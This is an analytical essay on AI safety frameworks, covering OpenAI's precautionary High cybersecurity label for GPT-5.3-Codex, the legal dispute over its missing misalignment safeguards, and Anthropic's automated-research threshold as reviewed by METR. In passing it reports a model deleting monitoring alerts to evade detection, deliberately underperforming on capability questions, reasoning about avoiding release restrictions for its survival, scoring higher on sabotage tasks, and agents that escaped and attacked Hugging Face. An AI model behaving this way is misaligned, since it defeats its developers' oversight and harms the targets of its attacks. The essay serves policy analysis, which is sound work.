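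## GPT-5.3-Codex: what a precautionary label commits a developer to

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, although it had not established that the model had reached that threshold. Anthropic had made much the same choice with Claude Opus 4. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of leaving out one of the safeguards its framework required, and of breaking a new California law by doing so.

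### The evidence for High

A model is at High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past attacks that did severe harm in either way all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. OpenAI tests each skill with its own benchmark and "canary threshold". A model must meet all three thresholds to count as High, but meeting them doesn't prove that it is.

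GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to meet all three. GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications. It scored 87%, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The two models did equally well on professional capture-the-flag challenges.

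The third benchmark, Cyber Range, is better evidence. A model has to attack simulated networks, and it passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor passed 8. In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how the program behaved, and use that to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed.

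OpenAI also found two faults in the scenarios. In a scenario about evading detection, the model set off too many alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and captured the flag. In another, it took a password from a logging service instead of exploiting the planted weakness in the encryption. After OpenAI fixed both faults, the model solved the second scenario as intended but failed the first, so its score is 12 rather than 13. The correction is fair, but the discarded success is still some evidence of real skill, because an intruder who deletes the alerts has evaded detection.

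Other evidence weighed against High capability. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attacks in a separate set from the security company Irregular. In Irregular's simpler challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did better than GPT-5.3-Codex at attacking networks (100% against 86%) and at finding and exploiting flaws (80% against 72%). The comparison is rough because Irregular used different agent software for the two models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as "a conservative deployment posture".

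OpenAI was right not to rule out High on this evidence, because a developer can't rule out a capability when the model has met every threshold the developer set to test for it. The 12 passes don't prove that the model could attack a hardened target, since Cyber Range has no defenders who respond to an intruder and its networks are tidier than real ones.

### "Treated as" and "reached"

OpenAI said in the system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached High but could not rule it out, so it was activating the safeguards. "Treated as High" is not one of the findings that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make under the framework.

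Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out that qualification when he announced on X that this was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who saw only his post would have thought OpenAI had determined that the model reached that level, when it had applied the label as a precaution.

OpenAI described its next such model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, more carefully, as the first general-purpose model "to have implemented mitigations for High capability in Cybersecurity". With this wording, OpenAI reported what it had done without claiming anything about what the model can do.

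In May, OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document on legal requirements, that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. The document adds that passing some evaluations "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". But it doesn't specify whether a model treated as High needs every safeguard that a model proven to be High would need.

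### The missing safeguard

For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's 2025 framework lists tight security, safeguards against misuse by customers, and support for cyberdefence. If the company uses the model widely in-house, the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions. These safeguards matter because a model that can hack could disable the systems that monitor it.

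OpenAI put the misuse safeguards in place. Inside the company, it relied mainly on a system that reviewed the model's work afterward. It admitted in the system card that this would not prevent harm to a standard "adequate for a Safeguards Report", OpenAI's assessment of whether its protections are sufficient.

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, therefore accused OpenAI of releasing the model without a required safeguard. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint on 10 February. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that the misalignment safeguards apply only to a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

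The disagreement comes from two neighbouring columns of one table. The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. The risk column describes a model bypassing OpenAI's controls in conjunction with "a Long-range Autonomy capability".

The Midas Project reads High cyber capability as the threshold for these safeguards, and takes the words about autonomy only as an explanation of why the safeguards matter. OpenAI reads the safeguards as a response to a risk, so they aren't needed when part of that risk is missing. The safeguards column is headed "guidelines", which slightly supports OpenAI's reading. The framework's separate entry on long-range autonomy does little to settle the dispute, because it calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model is at High in *any* category but doesn't make clear whether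 the model must also have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the condition explicit in a later version. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Some readers had linked these safeguards to cybersecurity long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the framework's 2025 version, named cyber as the only category that triggers them.

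The Midas Project's reading fits the table better. OpenAI's reading is a sensible policy, but a company that wants such a condition should write it beside the requirement before it has a model to release. OpenAI published its clarification in the system card for the model that the clarification excused from the requirement.

### A rule-out standard for one skill and proof for another

OpenAI could have satisfied both readings by accepting that the safeguard applied and writing a report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. In such a report, OpenAI would have had to show that the model lacked autonomy, whereas under its own reading it needed no report unless the model had demonstrated autonomy.

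This would have been hard to show. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and used proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a command line. It said the model "did not demonstrate" the ability in those tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. The Midas Project objected that this proves little, especially since OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

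OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to one model. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not measure autonomy well. A developer can defend treating two capabilities differently if one is much less likely or its safeguards are much more burdensome, but OpenAI made neither argument publicly.

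Some of the evidence also pointed towards autonomy. OpenAI took the Cyber Range results to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's CAISI saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did worse on questions about its abilities, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. Its average best-of-ten score on sabotage tasks was 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex.

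These results are a good reason to require a written argument instead of treating the lack of demonstrated danger as sufficient. They don't show that the model was dangerous inside OpenAI, because Apollo had told it to commit the sabotage, the tasks were short, and covert behaviour was rare overall.

### What became of the complaint

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. Which reading is legally correct remains an open question.

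The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the dispute. OpenAI's agents had worked for days without direction, so the long-range autonomy condition that OpenAI had relied on in February no longer seemed to excuse it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asking "where are the safeguards now". Different models carried out the attack, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but OpenAI had models that plainly met the condition only about five months after it considered GPT-5.3-Codex insufficiently autonomous.

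Constantin reports that by August OpenAI was introducing closer monitoring, which required about 20% more computing. If the safeguard missing in February would have required a similar increase, OpenAI had a substantial reason to prefer the narrower reading.

In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI's governance framework has three risk tiers for each of several dangers, including loss of control, but that OpenAI had not published a tier for any major model since May. It had rated GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity under its older framework, which defines that level in almost the same words as the governance framework's top cyber tier, but the older framework has no equivalent for the loss-of-control tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident that it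 had complied. The governance framework gives OpenAI some room, because it commits the company to using the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the new AI law. A developer can therefore be sued over its safety promises even if nobody tests them under the AI law, which was written for that purpose.

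### Users whom the safeguards flagged by mistake

The label also affected customers. OpenAI's monitoring system first picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second AI model then judges whether they are dangerous. Some risky requests were routed to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. OpenAI warned at launch that this might affect legitimate developers and security staff while it calibrated the system.

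A customer's log posted in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 answering a request on 12 February. The customer had already noticed that the service had become slower and felt different. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained of "false triggers" and quoted official advice to verify one's identity to regain access. OpenAI planned to notify users when it had rerouted them.

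The product displayed such a notice by late April, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post (Vaughan, 2026). After repeated flags, OpenAI could also reroute everything an account sent until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired.

Verification didn't fully solve the problem. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) collected continuing reports of false flags, apparently triggered in some cases by ordinary programming words such as "token" and "secrets". A flag could carry over into unrelated sessions, and some affected users could not complete verification. Because these are users' complaints, they show the kind of problem but not how many users it affected, and no reliable figure is available.

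OpenAI's own tests showed that false flags were likely. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the answers that the second model flagged were actually in the risky categories. OpenAI accepted the false flags because it wanted to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, though the monitor still missed 22.2% of the dangerous prompts.

Those percentages don't apply directly to ordinary traffic, which contains fewer borderline cases but also far fewer dangerous requests. Suppose 1,000 requests in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 800 dangerous requests and 4,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven will be correct. OpenAI recognises that false positives are a safety problem too, because reviewers may take longer to find a real attacker among them.

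Rerouting is gentler than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but silent rerouting can also distort test results. An outside researcher measuring GPT-5.3-Codex through the ordinary product might have received some answers from GPT-5.2 and underestimated the newer model. Developers should tell users whenever they substitute another model and give evaluators access without rerouting.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a different consequence for businesses that use its newer High and Critical models through their own software. If their traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily limit their access while it reviews the activity.

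### What the law attaches to an alarm

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Developers can choose what to promise in the framework, as Johnston pointed out to Forlini. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

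SB 53 does not require a developer to report an unverified capability result as an incident. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

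A developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A perfect score on a hacking benchmark fits none of the incident categories, and even the attack on Hugging Face could probably qualify only under the last one, because nobody was hurt.

Test results can still become public through SB 53, which requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of risk from models it uses internally. An alarm that is part of either kind of assessment should therefore appear in a summary, but possibly months later and without much detail.

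New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It likewise requires large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents urgently, but it allows only 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could check a disputed safeguard while the developer still has time to add it, whereas a watchdog's complaint or a fine after the release would come too late.

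The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says it applies the code by documenting its risk assessment in a report for each model, and updating the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for considering the risk acceptable has been "materially undermined". An alarm would probably require an update if the developer couldn't explain it, but might not if the developer could explain it quickly. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. If it finds that it has not followed its framework, it promises to draw up a plan to fix this.

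These duties cover the withdrawal of a label in much less detail. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but reclassifying one model under an unchanged framework is not such a change. OpenAI also considers an update to its European report unnecessary if a model is "similarly safe or safer". A developer could therefore withdraw a High label between releases without publishing its reasons, as long as it made no misleading statement. Google's unexplained finding about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think shows why this matters.

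### Whether legal duties discourage alarms

GPT-5.3-Codex is an uncomfortable example for anyone who wants companies to err on the side of caution. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting a safeguard for High models only because OpenAI had classified the model as High. If OpenAI had said the evidence was too weak for that classification, it would have avoided this accusation, but critics could have questioned whether its tests justified a lower one.

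Written alarms can also become evidence. In its complaint, California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous". But a company gains little protection by failing to notice a problem, since California also accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. That weakens the argument a cautious lawyer might make for having staff put fewer worries in writing.

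The fines are a weak deterrent in either direction. SB 53's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Delay, bad publicity and a wider lawsuit probably matter more to them.

SB 53 may do more to make companies write vaguer promises than to make them hide alarms. The Midas Project based its original complaint on a specific requirement in OpenAI's 2025 framework for safeguards against misalignment at High cyber capability. The governance framework that OpenAI now designates for SB 53 has no matching requirement, and OpenAI describes the older document as containing practices that can go beyond the law. Nothing shows that OpenAI separated the two to avoid liability, and a company may reasonably want room to promise more than the law demands. But the disputed promise may be harder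 to enforce now than it was in February.

Better wording could remove much of the incentive to stay quiet. A framework should define a precautionary designation separately from a determination, and state that the designation is not an admission that the model has the capability. It should also specify that the designation triggers every safeguard attached to the threshold. If a safeguard depends on a second capability, such as autonomy, the developer should apply that safeguard unless it can show in writing that the model lacks the second capability. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards, but only after making a case that others could examine.

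Lawmakers could help by preventing courts from treating a good-faith alarm, by itself, as proof that a model was dangerous or that the developer broke the law. SB 53's ban on misleading claims already has a similar exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A new protection for alarms should not cover what the developer does after raising one. Otherwise, a company could label every model High, apply weak safeguards and claim immunity.

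## Anthropic's AI research threshold: an alarm that depends on explaining the cause

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on both how much AI progress has sped up and why. The company can measure a doubling in the pace of progress and still conclude that it has not met the threshold if it attributes the speed-up to new staff or more computing power. In April 2026, it set aside signs of faster progress because it believed that people, not AI, were responsible. In November, it determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected to happen rather than what it had already observed.

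### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The doubling has to hold against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
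- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to speed up even more.

The aim is to catch the start of a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research that produces better AI.

The policy defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, a company would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

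Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less. In the example, training compute still grows only threefold, so better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain. That is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI help doesn't give them more of it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' productivity and computing power for experiments matter equally. If that computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress speeds up only by the square root of the productivity gain. Applied to Anthropic's example, the model gives these results.

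| Researchers' productivity | Gain in one year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 1× |
| Doubled | 14-fold | 1.2× |
| 4 times normal | 27-fold | 1.5× |
| 9 times normal | 81-fold | 2× |
| 12 times normal | 135-fold | 2.2× |

Cotra thinks Anthropic's researchers might now need to be about ten times as productive to maintain the doubled pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

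Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubled productivity. Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. A company using it would have raised an alarm when, in this model, progress was only 20% faster than normal.

The July revision also ruled out the case where AI makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a shortage of computing power would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, and help from AI brings it back to 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been otherwise, but the threshold isn't met because the measured rate hasn't changed. Anthropic excluded this case because such a trend might continue. It might also end suddenly. If the shortage eased and AI still doubled the rate, the next year's gain would be 81-fold.

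### A year of determinations

Both what Anthropic assessed and what it concluded changed over the year. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements and, for later documents, on the accounts in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, and Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Had not crossed the earlier threshold, which concerned entry-level research work |
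| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Faster progress, but human research caused it |
| August | Models up to 15 July | AI was speeding up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| Late September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
| 2 November | The company as a whole | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
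| 10 November | The company as a whole | Threshold met, on expected progress |

The last two entries are compatible. The first is about one model, and the second about where Anthropic's research is heading.

### Asking the staff

In February, Anthropic still had to decide whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Its automated tests were little help because its models had nearly reached the maximum scores, so it relied heavily on asking employees.

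The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a survey of 16 staff. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought it probably could with better supporting software, and two thought it already was one. Anthropic then contacted those five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It found that each of them had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or was more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into such a replacement within three months.

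Anthropic therefore went back only to the people whose answers would have raised the alarm. It had a fair reason to check, because someone who doubts that a model can manage a week-long task probably doesn't think it can replace a colleague. But the eleven others might also have misunderstood the question, for example by imagining a replacement who never needs supervision. The card describes no follow-up with them. As with METR's corrected scores, checking only one kind of answer could move the result in only one direction. Employees may also feel some pressure to reconsider an inconvenient answer when their company asks about it.

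The sample was also tiny. Even if none of 16 randomly chosen employees thinks a model could replace a researcher, up to about 17% of all staff might still think so, at 95% confidence.

METR (2026) reviewed the February Risk Report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This mistake made the result look more reassuring, although using 15 answers instead of 16 would raise the upper limit only from 17% to 18%.

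METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that METR received the survey questions and details of the follow-up, so someone outside Anthropic could at least examine the procedure.

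Anthropic also asks staff how much faster AI makes them. The forum thread *wunan's shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card in which heavy users' median estimate was a twofold speedup and their mean estimate was more than threefold. One commenter doubts the figures because METR has found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Even if the estimates are accurate, a twofold gain is far below what the threshold requires. Such surveys are less useful for deciding whether Anthropic has met the threshold than for tracking change, provided it asks the same people the same question each time.

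### The Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, tested the policy more seriously because measured progress had sped up. Anthropic combined many benchmark scores into a single index and compared its slope before and after a bend in the trend. According to the model's system card, progress was roughly two to four times as fast after the bend, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. This could have satisfied the first part of the definition.

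Anthropic decided that the model did not meet the threshold, because human research had produced the gains it could identify. It interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence and the hardest to publish, because the advances were commercially sensitive.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four other possible explanations, including chance, more computing power and researchers working faster with AI. The jump could also have been a one-off. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* links an earlier acceleration to the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new technique like this can raise capabilities across the industry without any feedback loop.

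Anthropic was probably right about Mythos Preview. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast in the simple model above. They had also done much of the research behind Mythos Preview with weaker models. METR later judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

But any new model would look less concerning than it should on this test. Researchers build each model with help from its predecessors, so interviews about how they built it show how useful the older models were. The new model might already be speeding up work on its successor. Anthropic's interviews could explain the jump in April, but they could not show that AI would play an equally small part in the next jump.

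### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR had much more direct access to the evidence later in the year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work but did not pay METR.

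*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the data included scores for unreleased models and the date each model became available to most employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old rate of progress. When the unreleased internal models are included, the speed-up looks more like a lasting change, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

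| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

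The main result is just below the doubling in the policy, but the interval extends well above it. Treating the interval as half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as with METR's time horizons, gives a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is over two. This calculation does not account for the choice of analysis or the other evidence METR saw. If a developer had to rule out a doubling before continuing without extra safeguards, these figures would not be enough to rule it out.

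METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. A model can improve at those without improving as much at choosing which experiment to run. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", so a doubling on benchmarks might not count as a doubling under the threshold.

### How much of it was AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed that this was uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried far more ideas because they no longer needed a day or two to set up each experiment. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

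In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to the tenfold gain she thinks a doubling would need. But METR considered the polls very loose evidence because people voted with emoji reactions. Both estimates are imprecise, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Cotra works at METR but didn't work on this assessment, and she had seen only its public version. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That seems too strong if the decision rests on the benchmark index, which implies a slightly less than even chance of a doubling. The rest of METR's evidence might justify her conclusion, but readers can't check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".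 METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

Anthropic's stated reason was to avoid helping other developers accelerate. This is a more respectable reason than embarrassment, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger. But the more the evidence shows AI speeding up research, the stronger the case for hiding it, so outsiders would see the least in the cases that matter most.

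### A factor of 1.97

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had said in August. The public Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the company had plausibly exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

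Both versions were accurate, but "less than two" could mean 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reader who knew the figure was 1.97 would have realised that a small error could mean Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The dispute was therefore more about how openly Anthropic had described a close call than about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

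Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as saying that AI was speeding up research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the hidden details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The remarks Brinsa reports do not address the wording of the August report.

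### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced the determination in documents for its stock market listing. In the first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner reports that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, admitted that the company had missed such an acceleration in the past. In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its observations of current models.

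The policy allows this because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling for it to apply. Including expectations makes sense because benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for them to confirm a doubling might act a model generation too late. Anthropic's determination resembles Google's alert thresholds in this respect, since those are meant to warn of the next model.

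An expectation is also harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them. If progress turns out slower than Anthropic expects, outsiders won't know whether the forecast was wrong, the company changed its plans, or the doubling is just late.

A share prospectus is a strange place for a safety determination, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. Companies have a legal incentive to list risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over omissions. A company selling shares may also benefit if investors believe its research is accelerating. Both incentives favor announcing an alarm over suppressing one, but they don't show that the alarm is false.

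### What followed

The determination did not trigger a pause. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and promised further reports. For a company that has met this threshold, the policy sets out five plans:

- to carry out ambitious security research, including unconventional projects
- to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, from staff as well as from models
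- to test its models systematically for dangerous goals, partly by examining their internal workings
- to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes
- to publish Risk Reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert party

Some of this was under way before the alarm, including the security projects, which Anthropic had launched by April. The policy's industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow on its own, go further and call for protection even against top-tier states and malicious insiders.

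Anthropic has stricter duties for a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out important information, Anthropic must give outside reviewers a nearly unredacted copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It doesn't have to delay in that case if it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't match them.

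It is unclear whether the November determination activates any of these duties. Anthropic determined that its pace of progress met the threshold but said that its newest released model did not. A company could therefore be over the threshold without having any model that counts as highly capable. The promises of delay at least cover models Anthropic is about to develop. But OpenAI rates its GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that it was alone.

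This makes a false alarm less harmful, since Anthropic loses little by declaring the threshold met, but also makes a true alarm less useful. The company could apply most of the five plans without waiting for better evidence, and the case for doing so is similar to that for Claude Opus 4's safeguards.

### How to explain an alarm away

The attribution clause helps avoid false alarms when progress speeds up only temporarily. For example, a developer might raise a large sum, double its research staff, buy far more computing power and make two years of progress in one. It couldn't double everything again the next year, so progress would slow. An alarm based on pace alone would have been false because there was no feedback loop. The clause lets the developer wait for evidence that the acceleration will reinforce itself.

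But AI companies are always hiring people and buying computing power, so an alternative explanation is nearly always available. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. This experiment compute is different from the training compute that METR ruled out. After accounting for it, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

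Much of the disagreement could come from how people divide the credit. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing to the power of 0.45. Suppose AI triples effective labour and the company triples its research computing. The formula gives these rates of progress, with the original rate set at 1.

| | Same research computing | Triple research computing |
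|---|---|---|
| **Without AI help** | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| **With AI help** | 1.83 | 3.00 |

The rate of progress has risen by 2.00, from 1.00 to 3.00. AI accounts for 0.83 of that increase (41%) if we add it before the extra computing, but if we add it afterwards, it raises the rate from 1.64 to 3.00 (68% of the increase). Both calculations are valid, and they give different results because labour and computing make each other more useful. If the company bought the extra computing only because AI had made its researchers faster, some of the increase from computing should also be attributed to AI.

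On a plain reading of the policy, Anthropic meets the attribution clause with either figure. The clause requires only that it be *plausible* that the doubling is *substantially* due to automation, and 41% is a substantial share. This test is fairly easy to meet and close to a rule-out standard for the cause. A developer that wanted to dismiss the alarm could still attribute the other 59% to computing and call that the main cause. Anthropic doesn't define "substantially", so it would be hard to prove such a developer wrong.

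A developer can do something similar through its choice of baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest extended progress made without significant AI help. If a developer counts a fast year as free of such help even though AI was already contributing, the baseline rises and current progress no longer counts as a doubling. A slow period has the opposite effect, and Brinsa notes that Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have exaggerated the later increase.

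A developer can also accept the measurements and still dismiss an alarm by disputing its cause. If a contaminated test sets off an alarm, new questions can show whether the model has the skill. But if the developer attributes the progress to a good idea from its staff, the evidence is in interviews and research plans, which the developer has strong commercial reasons to keep secret.

### Data that could separate the causes

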